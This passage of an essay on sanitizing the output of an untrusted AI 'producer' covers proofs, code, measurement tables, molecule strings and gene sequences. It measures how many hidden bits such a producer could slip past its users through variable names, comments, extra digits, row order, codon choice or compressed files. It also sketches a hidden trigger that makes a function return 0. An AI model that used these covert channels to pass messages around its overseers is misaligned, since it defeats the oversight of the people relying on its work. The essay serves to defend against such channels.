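The check also doesn't cover any paper that comes with the proof. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT an argument for the theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1 that relied on the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, although the written argument was still wrong.

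Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One lemma in the paper needs four extra derivatives to control a certain function, while the closest Lean result needs five. A later estimate differs in both its bound and its argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the mismatches do not cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked. But anyone who reads the paper is reading the producer's own wording and emphasis, in a text that Lean has not checked. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve this problem, because someone would have to check the translation.

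### Shortening a proof

Users who want to read the proof have to accept many more of the producer's choices. Asking for the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs isn't practical for a long theorem, so existing tools instead shorten the proof and check the new version with Lean.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) built such a tool, *ProofOptimizer*, because AI provers are trained only for correctness and often write very long proofs. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad runs to 4,357 lines, 16 times the length of the informal proof. ProofOptimizer first deletes steps that change nothing. A language model with 7 billion parameters then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the tool repeats the process with the shortest valid one. The team trained the model by rewarding valid shorter proofs, so it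 needed no human examples.

The average cuts were large:

- 87% on 194 proofs from MiniF2F, a set of competition-style problems
- 57% on 75 proofs from PutnamBench, which uses problems from an undergraduate competition
- 49% on four Seed-Prover proofs from the 2025 Olympiad

The first two figures average the percentage cut for each proof, so short and long proofs count equally. On PutnamBench the mean length fell by only 45%, from 1,468 tokens to 811, because the longest proofs shrank by a smaller percentage.

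A shorter proof has less room for hidden information. If the producer could hide one bit in each token, the average MiniF2F proof could carry 334 hidden bits before shortening and 75 after. But shortening doesn't produce a normal form, because two proofs of the same theorem can shrink to different short proofs. The shortening model also influences which proof comes out, and Lean checks only that the proof is valid.

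### Removing the choice of layout

In the 1930s, the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved a theorem that comes closer to a normal form. It shows that a proof never needs intermediate claims, because one can replace each use of a claim with the claim's own proof. Doing this makes two proofs identical if they differ only in how their authors divided them into claims. But it can also make proofs too large for anyone to write out. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found proofs in mathlib that would grow by a factor of at least 2³⁰⁰.

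Aryal also uses a milder rule, which keeps an intermediate claim only if it makes the proof smaller. If the proof uses a claim u times and the claim's own proof has size s, the claim stays when

(u − 1) × s > u + 1

If a proof uses a claim of size 10 twice, the claim passes, because 10 is greater than 3. A claim used only once never passes. Aryal designed the rule for measurement, but a sanitizer could apply it to every proof. The producer would then still choose the method of proof, but would no longer decide which of its claims to state separately.

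To measure how well different authors arrange their proofs, Aryal compiled a random 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics and compared them with mathlib, using the same version of Lean for both. The first measure is how many proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them. A proof could be made smaller by stating each repeated piece once and reusing it, and the second measure is how much of that saving the author's own claims achieve.

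| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of at least ten steps | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 |
| Larger with their intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Available compression realized | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Same, in proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

Mathlib is a demanding standard, because reviewers polish its proofs before accepting them. Aryal therefore added two human research projects that, like OpenAI's model, aimed to prove particular results. Their proofs fall between Mathlib's and the model's on every measure. Automation could also explain the gap between Mathlib and the model, because some tactics generate long, repetitive calculations that no author can tidy up. Leaving out proofs that use such tactics narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Mathlib also does better when Aryal compares proofs of similar size.

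The human comparison covers only 11 projects from two efforts. The measure counts only exact repetitions, so it misses the more useful kind of lemma, which states a general fact that the proof applies to several different cases. Naming every repetition worth naming would make the average OpenAI proof only about 8% smaller than the version with no intermediate claims. ProofOptimizer's far larger cuts probably come mostly from changing the argument itself, although Gu and colleagues studied a different prover and measured length in tokens of text.

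The 40% figure is the most useful for sanitizing, because a producer could put something of its own in each unnecessary claim. A program can remove these claims without affecting the theorem. But the same rule would also delete the 74% of intermediate claims in mathlib that appear only once in the rest of the proof. Human authors often write such claims to show a reader where the argument is going.

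Names create the same conflict. Aryal trained a simple language model on mathlib and found OpenAI's text harder to predict. Names accounted for 76% of the difference. A sanitizer can replace the local names in a proof with h1, h2 and so on, and the proof remains valid, but readers lose the hints the original names gave about what they refer to.

### Truth and understanding

How much these losses matter depends on what people want from a proof. On one view, the product of mathematics is knowledge of which statements are true. Once a theorem is in a library, other mathematicians can cite it by name and build on it without reading its proof. They only need to know that the theorem is true, so they lose almost nothing when the proof is sanitized.

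The mathematician William Thurston took a different view in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, arguing that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding and that proving theorems is only part of it. On this view, a theorem without a readable proof lacks most of its value. The unit distance result supports Thurston. The five mathematicians who rewrote the proof traced its main ideas to earlier work, and one of them, Will Sawin, later worked out an explicit constant for the result. Neither would have been possible if they had known only that the conjecture was false.

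People can gain this understanding without keeping the producer's text by rebuilding the result in their own form. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. It claimed that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently checked the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

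The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is three lines of formulas. Anyone can confirm with a short calculation that the map is reversible near every point and that it sends three different points to the same place. The calculation proves that the counterexample is correct but doesn't explain why it works. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the construction "appears like a massive miracle". By Tao's count, 1,299 coefficients have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

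Others had already explained the example geometrically, and Tao set out to do so with fewer unexplained coincidences and less specialized machinery. His explanation starts with a map that multiplies a linear expression by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors. Any of the three could have been the linear expression, with the other two forming the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same output and the map can't be reversed as a whole.

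The map can still be reversed locally. As long as the linear factor's root is distinct from the roots of the quadratic, a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, so someone who knows roughly where the linear factor's root was can still pick it out. The remaining step is to restrict the map to a suitable three-dimensional slice whose inputs can be relabelled as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao showed by calculation that one type of slice works, but had no fully satisfying geometric explanation.

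Tao's map has different coefficients from Alpöge's, and a simple change of variables turns one into the other. Tao's version therefore keeps the mathematical idea but would have lost a message hidden in the original coefficients. The rebuilding wasn't entirely independent of AI, since Tao disclosed using a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. It also took a leading mathematician's time to work through one short counterexample, while OpenAI's library alone contains 524 projects.

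## Computer code

Users have to keep and run a program to benefit from it, whereas they can leave a proof unread once it has been checked. Sanitizing code therefore means rewriting it to do the same job in a form that the AI didn't choose. How much the rewrite can change depends on whether only a computer will read the result or a programmer will also have to maintain it.

### One function in five layers

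Suppose the hospital asks its producer for a function that works out how many boxes of gloves to order, with 100 gloves in a box. The producer writes this in the programming language C:

```c
int boxes_to_order(int weekly_use, int weeks, int stock)
{
  int reserve = weekly_use / 10;
  int needed = weekly_use*weeks - stock;
  // Round up, because suppliers won't split a box.
  if (needed <= 0) return 0;
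  return (needed + 99) / 100;
}
```

The hospital specified the function's name and the order of its three inputs, because its other software has to call the function. The producer chose everything else.

The first layer is standard formatting, in which a tool applies the same rules for spacing, indentation and line breaks to every program. This removes choices such as whether to put spaces around the multiplication sign, as well as extra spaces at the ends of lines, which most people never see. A maintainer loses almost nothing, and many teams already format their code this way. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) lists whitespace, indentation and comment patterns among the features researchers use to identify a program's author, so formatting also removes some evidence of authorship.

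The second layer removes comments. The compiler ignores them, so they can contain any text, including instructions to the next AI model that reads the file. But removing them also removes the reason for the rounding. If a supplier later agrees to split boxes, the maintainer can't tell from the code that this line depended on the old policy. Error messages are also free text, and a sanitizer can't delete them without changing what the program does.

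The third layer renames the variables v1, v2 and so on, in order of appearance. If each of the five variables here has sixteen acceptable names, the producer can encode 20 bits of information in its choice of names. Renaming by rule removes all 20 bits. It also leaves the maintainer with "v1 * v2 - v3", which is correct but doesn't show that v3 is the stock. The hospital could avoid much of this loss by naming the inputs in its specification, since names the hospital picks carry no information from the producer.

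The fourth layer removes unused code. Nothing uses the variable "reserve", so a tool can delete that line. Unused code is a roomy hiding place because it can be any length and contain any valid calculation. The maintainer might lose a half-finished feature or a debugging aid. The order of the layers matters here. If the sanitizer has already renamed "reserve" to v4 and "needed" to v5, deleting the line leaves a gap in the numbering, which reveals that something used to be there. The sanitizer therefore has to number the variables again:

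```c
int boxes_to_order(int v1, int v2, int v3)
{
    int v4 = v1 * v2 - v3;
    if (v4 <= 0)
        return 0;
    return (v4 + 99) / 100;
}
```

Some of the producer's choices are still visible. It could have multiplied v2 by v1, or tested whether v4 was less than 1.

The last layer is compilation, which translates the function into instructions for a processor. An optimizing compiler will often produce the same instructions for "v4 <= 0" and "v4 < 1", because the two tests give the same result for every whole number. Compilation removes nearly everything a maintainer needs, but the hospital loses nothing if it only wants to run the function. Decompilers can turn machine code back into something like C, but they can't reliably recover the original names, and the comments are gone.

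### What survives compilation

Even machine code contains traces of its author. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015), Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues compiled solutions from Google Code Jam, a contest in which many programmers solve the same problems. They translated the machine code back into assembly language and approximate C, then selected the features that best distinguished the programmers. A classifier trained on programs by known authors identified the right programmer among 100 candidates up to 96% of the time, and among 600 candidates 83% of the time. Optimization and the removal of debugging symbols reduced its accuracy only modestly. Accuracy was lower for code from outside the contest, at 65% with 50 programmers from the code-sharing site GitHub.

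Later work casts doubt on the highest figures. Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, repeated the contest experiment, possibly with different authors and tasks, and reached only about 63% with 100 authors. Many of the most useful features had little to do with style. One tool had misread stored data as instructions, and those errors produced 29 of its 33 top features. The compiler also writes the source file's name into the program, where a classifier can pick it up.

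Fano's inequality converts such error rates into a minimum amount of information. With 100 equally likely authors, 96% accuracy means the machine code carries at least 6.1 bits about who wrote it, and 63% accuracy means at least 3.2 bits.

A leaked file name is a flaw in a study of coding style, but it also matters for sanitizing, because a producer that names the file can put a message in the name. The hospital should therefore rename the file before compiling it. The contest programmers weren't trying to send a message, and a producer that deliberately encoded one in the structure of its code could probably get more bits through.

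Researchers have since tried to identify which language model wrote a program, as in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports that structural patterns make this possible with high accuracy. Formatting and renaming leave most of that structure in place. Language models can also identify human authors. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), they picked the right author from more than 500 C++ programmers 65% of the time, given one earlier sample from each.

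A second model could rewrite the code to hide the first model's habits. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this task, and cites earlier research in which attribution was much less accurate when authors disguised their style or imitated someone else's. But the second model now makes all the small choices, so rewriting only helps a user who trusts it more than the first.

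### Why code has no general normal form

A perfect normalizer would give two programs identical text if and only if they behave the same. Nobody can build one, because it could be used to tell whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every possible program.

For any program M, we can write a program Q that runs M, discards the result and then prints 0. If M stops, Q behaves exactly like a one-line program that prints 0, but if M runs forever, Q never prints anything. A perfect normalizer would therefore turn Q and the one-line program into the same text if M stops, and only if M stops. Comparing the two texts would solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do, so a perfect normalizer can't exist.

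In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a more general theorem about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it. Behaving the same as the hospital's function is such a property.

Even short programs can be hard to normalize. For example, a program could take a positive whole number, apply the steps of the Collatz conjecture until it reaches 1, and then print 1. The conjecture is true exactly when this program is equivalent to one that prints 1 immediately, so a normalizer would have to settle the conjecture before it could merge the two. Finding unused code raises the same problem, because a line that comes after a call to another program is unused if that program never stops. Practical tools delete the code they can show to be unused and keep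 the rest.

A sanitizer can merge many equivalent programs despite Rice's theorem, which only means that it will always miss some. The theorem doesn't apply to certain kinds of code. The glove function, for example, has no loops and takes three 32-bit numbers, so a computer could in principle compare it with another version on every input, but checking all 2⁹⁶ combinations at a billion a second would take about 2.5 trillion years. Tools that reason about all inputs at once can often determine quickly whether two such short functions are equivalent, but they struggle as programs grow.

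### Restricted languages, tests and proofs

One way around Rice's theorem is to accept only programs in a simpler language. If the hospital allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication of whole numbers, a sanitizer could multiply out every formula and sort the terms. Two formulas would then become the same text exactly when they always gave the same answer. The calculation of v4 fits this language, but rounding up to whole boxes doesn't. Requiring every program to stop isn't enough, because in many languages with that guarantee, no algorithm can always decide whether two programs are equivalent.

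Restrictions also help with verification. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated cryptographic code from the language Rust into Lean to prove it correct. With one of their two translation tools, they kept to functions that have bounded loops and only calculate a result from their inputs, because the tool was unreliable on some other code. Much ordinary software can't be written that way because it stores data, communicates over networks or waits for user input.

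Tests work on any program, but they cover only the inputs that somebody tries. The glove function adds 99 before dividing, and when v4 is above 2,147,483,548 the sum no longer fits in a signed 32-bit integer, so the result is wrong. No sensible test of glove orders would include such a value. A hostile producer could choose a less conspicuous trigger and make the function return 0 whenever weekly use is exactly 48,611. Tests with random 32-bit values would hit that trigger about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

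Klaus and colleagues point out that fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, is also limited to detecting visible failures such as crashes and hangs, so it would miss an order that is one box short. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers errors of this kind, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave without triggering automated tools. The company tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

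A proof can cover every input, but only for the properties in its specification. A proof that the glove function never crashes would also hold for a function that always returns 0. A full specification would require the function to return the smallest whole number of boxes that covers the need, and would limit the inputs so that the arithmetic doesn't overflow. Each allowed input would then have one correct answer, so the producer could not choose what the function returns.

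The code still reflects the producer's choices about how to write it, but the hospital can keep the function in a sealed system and see only its outputs. The proof guarantees that these outputs are the same however the code is written. The producer could then communicate only through side effects that the specification omits, such as how long the function takes to return an output.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI systems should prove their code correct so that people don't have to review it, since a proof checker will reject any invalid proof. That works if someone other than the AI controls what the proof is about. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe what can happen when the AI translates the code into a formal model. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how a database called Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially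 the textbook description of the underlying method, taken from the appendix of the original paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such translations scored near 100% for correct syntax but only around 46% for matching the code.

### Proofs about compiled programs

Several projects in late 2026 avoided this problem by proving statements about the machine code itself, so the user doesn't have to trust the compiler or a translation of the source code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest of these projects, a collaboration between Anthropic and a company called Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

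The project started from existing fuzz tests, which each feed generated data into a library at a particular entry point and check for a crash. Claude proved that 239 of these tests would pass on every permitted input, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. The work took a few weeks and, according to Keles (2026) in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, produced a billion lines of Rocq.

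EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits:

- The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, which are checks that programmers write into their code. They don't rule out other bugs.
- They cover the chosen entry points, not everything a library can do.
- Each input has to be smaller than 64 megabytes.
- They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

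Claude also patched some of the libraries first, so those proofs apply to the patched versions. The guarantees are valuable because memory errors can let an attacker take over a computer. But they do little to limit a hostile producer's choices. An image library that hid a message by changing a few pixels would satisfy the same theorem, as long as it never crashed.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved more about a narrower piece of software, the reference implementation of the encrypted messaging protocol Signal. Google DeepMind's agents proved, for example, that stealing today's keys doesn't expose earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which users have to trust. That is about 250 times shorter than the proof, but still a lot to read carefully.

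EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the compiled program was a test harness for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels such as timing among the things the proof left out. Omitting key generation is an important gap for sanitizing because keys are supposed to look random, so a hostile program could choose them to encode a message, much as Simmons's sender could choose between two valid encryptions.

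RISC-V is a relatively simple processor design to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program for x86, which is more complicated and much more common in practice. Keles welcomes proofs about machine code but points out that the models of the processor and of Linux could be wrong. Keles also wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

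### The lean-zip case

The file compression program lean-zip shows why that wording matters. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved its compression code correct. One of the main theorems is that if the program compresses any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompresses the result, the user gets the original back.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of lean-zip and had Claude attack it, without revealing that anyone had verified the code. Claude launched 16 fuzzers, which ran the code more than 105 million times over about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, and Claude called it one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analyzed. Claude could evidently understand the code without its documentation, although nobody repeated the search on the full version for comparison.

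The search did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. The agents had proved nothing about this part. An archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip used that number without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash.

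The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. If a program requested an array of nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. The total was too large for a 64-bit number and wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes for the array. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime was correct, but a proof about the compiled program would have had to cover the runtime as well.

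The compression theorem also doesn't rule out hidden messages. Many different compressed files decompress to the same data, and the theorem holds whichever one the program writes, so a hostile compressor could encode a message in its choice of file. The user can remove the message by decompressing the file and compressing the data again with a trusted program that always produces the same file from the same data.

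### Small components and large systems

Code is easiest to sanitize when it is small, has a specification that determines every output, and will be read only by a computer. The glove function qualifies, as do many routines for sorting, compression and cryptography. Even the largest well-known examples are modest. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C and a proof that it meets its specification exactly on every input. Experts spent years on that specification. AI has since greatly reduced the effort of writing the proofs, but Klaus and colleagues found that people still had to design the specifications and choose the mathematical concepts used to state them.

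Even small components are harder to sanitize when speed matters. Two functions can return the same answers when one takes a second and the other takes an hour, and both satisfy a specification that covers only the answers. Fast code often has an unusual structure for good reason, so a normalizer that replaced it with the plainest version could remove the speed that made it valuable, but a user who keeps the fast version also keeps the structure the producer chose.

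Most large systems don't have a full specification. Python has a reference manual, but in practice its main implementation, CPython, defines the language. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean, test each copy against the real program and prove facts about it. By November 2026 the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean, and 16% of CPython had passed every stage, including review by a second agent. The work produced 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash CPython or corrupt its memory. In each case, somebody has to decide whether the behaviour is a mistake or something existing programs rely on, because a proof checker can't.

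Keles compares a database to the engine of a car, which has a simple, well-defined job, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which no formula exists. People who maintain a large system also need its names, comments and division into parts to find the right place to make a change. Renaming every variable by rule in a million lines of code would remove many of the choices made in writing it, but nobody could safely edit the result.

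The hospital would have to treat the parts of a complete ordering system differently. It could require a proof for the code that calculates the number of boxes and run that code in isolation. It could automatically format the code for the screens and reports, and perhaps have somebody rewrite the comments, but its programmers would have to read the rest of that code largely as the producer wrote it.

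## Scientific data and designs

An AI system working for a laboratory might deliver a table of measurements, the name of a molecule or the design of a protein. Many of the details it chooses have no scientific meaning, and a short program can remove them. But experiments sometimes depend on details that look like mere spelling, and researchers who keep a record for later study may not know yet which details they will need.

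### Rounding, units and row order

Suppose the hospital has an AI system run a machine that stretches Norvane's gloves until they tear. The machine is accurate to three digits, but the AI reports 7.13482906175524 newtons instead of 7.13. The AI can choose the twelve extra digits freely, which gives it 12 × log₂ 10, or about 40 bits, in which to hide information. Over a thousand gloves, it could hide about 5,000 characters of text. Rounding every reading to three digits removes anything hidden in the extra digits without losing any meaningful data.

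The hospital should test the machine and set the number of digits itself, because a producer that chose its own precision could claim fifteen digits. The producer still has some choice within the digits that remain. If the last digit is uncertain by two either way, the producer could report anything from 7.11 to 7.15 and nobody could show that it was wrong. By choosing among those five values, it can encode 2.3 bits per glove.

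Rounding also needs a rule for ties, since 6.125 lies halfway between 6.12 and 6.13. *UNF Version 6*, a specification from Dataverse, a software project for sharing research data, rounds to the nearest value and breaks ties in favour of an even last digit, which gives 6.12. The rule is part of a method for fingerprinting datasets. Dataverse's *Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF)* explains that the software normalizes the data and then computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that in practice differs whenever the normalized data differ. The same data saved by two statistics programs, SPSS and Stata, get the same fingerprint. The hospital could use fingerprints to check that equivalent tables match after normalization.

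The specification should also fix the unit for each column. Otherwise the producer could encode one bit per row by choosing between newtons and kilonewtons. The order of the rows can encode much more, because a thousand gloves can be listed in 1,000! orders, enough for about 8,529 bits. Sorting by serial number removes that choice only if the hospital numbered the gloves, since a producer that assigned the numbers would still control the order.

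### What coarser numbers cost

The hospital could limit the producer more by rounding further. Each extra digit it drops removes another 3.3 bits, but now it also loses real information. National statistical offices make a similar tradeoff when they blur their tables so that readers can't identify the people in them. Their purpose is closer to redaction, since they trust their own figures and are protecting the respondents, but they have measured how much accuracy they lose by blurring.

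*Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*, by the population research organization PRB, reports that the US Census Bureau withheld some tables for small areas from 1930 and also swapped the locations of similar households from 1990. In the 2010 data, for instance, it swapped a white couple living on Liberty Island, New York, with an Asian household. For 2020 it adopted differential privacy, a mathematical framework for adding random noise so that nobody can identify a person with any certainty, no matter which published tables they combine.

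The 2020 method adds a random amount to each count, then adjusts the results so that no count is negative and small areas add up to the larger areas that contain them. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, studied the bureau's trial runs of this method on the 2010 census, where swapping had left the total population of each area unchanged. The average error for a census block was 39.1 people before the adjustment and 4.9 after it. The median populated block has only 23 people.

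Census counts were never exact, though. Even without the noise, the average block count was off by about 5.5 people because the census missed some people and counted others by mistake, and by about 1.5 because of other errors. Kenny and colleagues estimate that the noise raised the variance of block counts by about 75%. The noise matters little in larger areas. In *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2022), the Census Bureau estimates that its effect on the count for a city of 2,500 ranges from a loss of five people to a gain of six, 90% of the time. For a county, the effect is about four people either way, while other errors range from a loss of 248 to a gain of 230.

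Tidying the numbers tended to add two or three people to small census blocks and remove people from large ones. Two independent runs also produced similar errors in the same places, so up to about 40% of the variance was systematic. A sanitizer can introduce the same kind of bias. For example, if a sensor's readings hover around zero, replacing the negative ones with zero raises the average. PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* reports that the published data still include blocks with children but no adults, and recommends combining small areas before using the figures.

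The United States is moving from adding noise to statistics to publishing coarser tables. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans noise in new statistical products. Coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) is the preferred method, and agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), these methods can reduce the amount and detail of published data, especially for small areas and groups.

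The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that it had less detail on race, no figures for the voting-age population, and block-level data for only some areas. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, predicts that statistics will become less useful or fewer, that protection will weaken, or both. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which protects data about companies, has switched to aggregation and rounding and says it can publish more data as a result. Dwork and the BEA may both be right, because coarsening large totals loses much less useful information than coarsening counts of a few people.

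The order of rounding and adding matters too. If ten wards each report four torn gloves and the hospital rounds each count to the nearest ten before adding them, it gets a total of zero instead of 40.

### Taking the analysis instead of the results

As public tables become coarser, Jarosz and colleagues expect more researchers to turn to Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, which give them access to restricted records. The hospital can use a similar arrangement with a producer it doesn't trust. It asks for the program that analyses the data, and runs that program itself:

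1. The hospital describes the columns of its data and gives the producer invented records for testing.
2. The producer writes the program, and the hospital sanitizes it like any other code.
3. The hospital runs the program in isolation on the real records, supplying any random numbers the program needs.
4. It rounds the results and puts them in a fixed table.

The Census Bureau's new rules still permit synthetic data for testing code, but not as the final published product.

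This is stronger than rounding because the producer, which hasn't seen the real records, can no longer simply make up a result. If it had seen them, it could write a program that printed numbers it had chosen in advance, or add a reasonable-looking condition that excluded one glove whose result it wanted to leave out.

The producer still chooses the method. With five two-way choices, such as mean or median, it has 32 possible analyses, or 5 bits. The hospital could run all 32 and see whether the conclusion changes. The hospital also needs data it trusts. If the producer operated the tearing machine, even an honest analysis would rely on the producer's numbers, so the hospital would have to repeat some of the tests.

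### One molecule, many spellings

Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, which dates from 1988. As *Molecular representations in AI-driven drug discovery* explains, a program numbers the atoms and follows the bonds from one atom to the next, so a different numbering can give a different string. The manual *SMILES*, from the chemical software company Daylight, includes these spellings of ethanol, the alcohol in many hand gels:

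| Spelling | What the writer did | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| `OCC` | Started from the oxygen | `CCO` |
| `[CH3][CH2][OH]` | Wrote out the hydrogens | `CCO` |
| `C-C-O` | Marked the single bonds | `CCO` |
| `C(O)C` | Started from the middle carbon | `CCO` |

Together with `CCO`, that makes five spellings, or 2.3 bits of choice. Larger molecules have many more, and researchers sometimes generate them to enlarge a training set. A canonicalization program removes the choice by numbering the atoms by a fixed rule. Another notation, InChI, has such a rule built in, and its string for ethanol is `InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3`.

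Different programs can produce different canonical SMILES for the same compound, as an example in *Current Challenges in Development of a Database of Three-Dimensional Chemical Structures* shows. Daylight's published method starts at the end of the longest chain, while two other programs start from the heaviest atom. These differences don't help the producer if the sanitizer always uses the same version of the same program, but they cause trouble when a laboratory searches for its string in a database built with another program.

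Failures within a single program are worse for sanitizing, because they let the producer choose between different strings for the same molecule. *Towards a Universal SMILES representation* (O'Boyle, 2012) used InChI's numbering to write canonical SMILES and tested the method on the 1.1 million compounds in the ChEMBL database. The method succeeded for 99.79% of them and failed for about 2,300. A sanitizer could catch many such cases by shuffling the order of the atoms several times and rejecting any molecule whose string changes.

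O'Boyle found no failures in a version that also applied InChI's own normalizations, which convert the structure to a standard form. But those steps can merge molecules a chemist wants to keep apart. For example, 2-pyridone and 2-hydroxypyridine have the same standard InChI because they differ only in the position of a hydrogen atom and the bonds around it. They readily turn into each other, so a storeroom can list them as one substance, but somebody studying how the molecule attaches to a protein may need to know which form is present.

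A sanitizer that kept only a molecule's atoms and bonds would give the same name to both mirror-image forms of carvone, although one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Daylight's "unique SMILES" records only atoms and bonds, while its "absolute SMILES" also records their three-dimensional arrangement.

No notation removes the choice of molecule. A producer that can recommend any compound in ChEMBL has about 20 bits of choice.

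### Spelling a protein in DNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a gene specifies each one with a codon, a group of three DNA letters. Of the 64 codons, three mark the end of the chain and the other 61 encode only twenty amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one codon.

| Codons for the same amino acid | Number of amino acids | Choice for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 9 | 1 bit |
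| 3 | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 5 | 2 bits |
| 6 | 3 | 2.58 bits |

If all twenty amino acids are equally common, the choice of codon can carry an average of about 1.4 bits per amino acid. A producer can therefore hide about 425 bits in the gene for a 300-amino-acid protein without changing the protein's sequence. Rewriting the gene with a fixed table of one codon for each amino acid removes all of these bits. The laboratory can also ask for only the amino acid sequence and write the DNA itself.

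The two genes encode the same amino acid sequence, but they may behave differently in a cell. The ribosome, which builds the protein, reads some codons more slowly than others, and many proteins start to fold while they are still being built. Changing the codons can therefore alter the timing of folding and give the protein a different shape.

Experiments in several organisms have found that synonymous codons can change the protein a gene produces. *Translational Control by Ribosome Pausing in Bacteria* reviews work on gamma-B crystallin, an eye lens protein, in which synonymous codons altered the protein's stability, solubility and shape. *Accurate prediction of cellular co-translational folding indicates proteins can switch* cites an experiment on SufI, a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. Faster codons in a normally slow stretch of the gene stopped one part of SufI from folding while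 the protein was being made.

*Molecular bases for strong phenotypic effects of single synonymous codon substitutions* reports that single synonymous codon changes in a bacterial toxin gene had strong effects, and computer analysis linked probable pauses in the middle of the gene to a more active toxin. In *Synonymous mutations in the phosphoglycerate kinase 1 gene induce an altered response*, researchers replaced a yeast gene with synonymous versions, and the cells responded differently to misfolded proteins. These studies don't show how often a fixed table would spoil a new design, so a laboratory would have to make the protein and test it.

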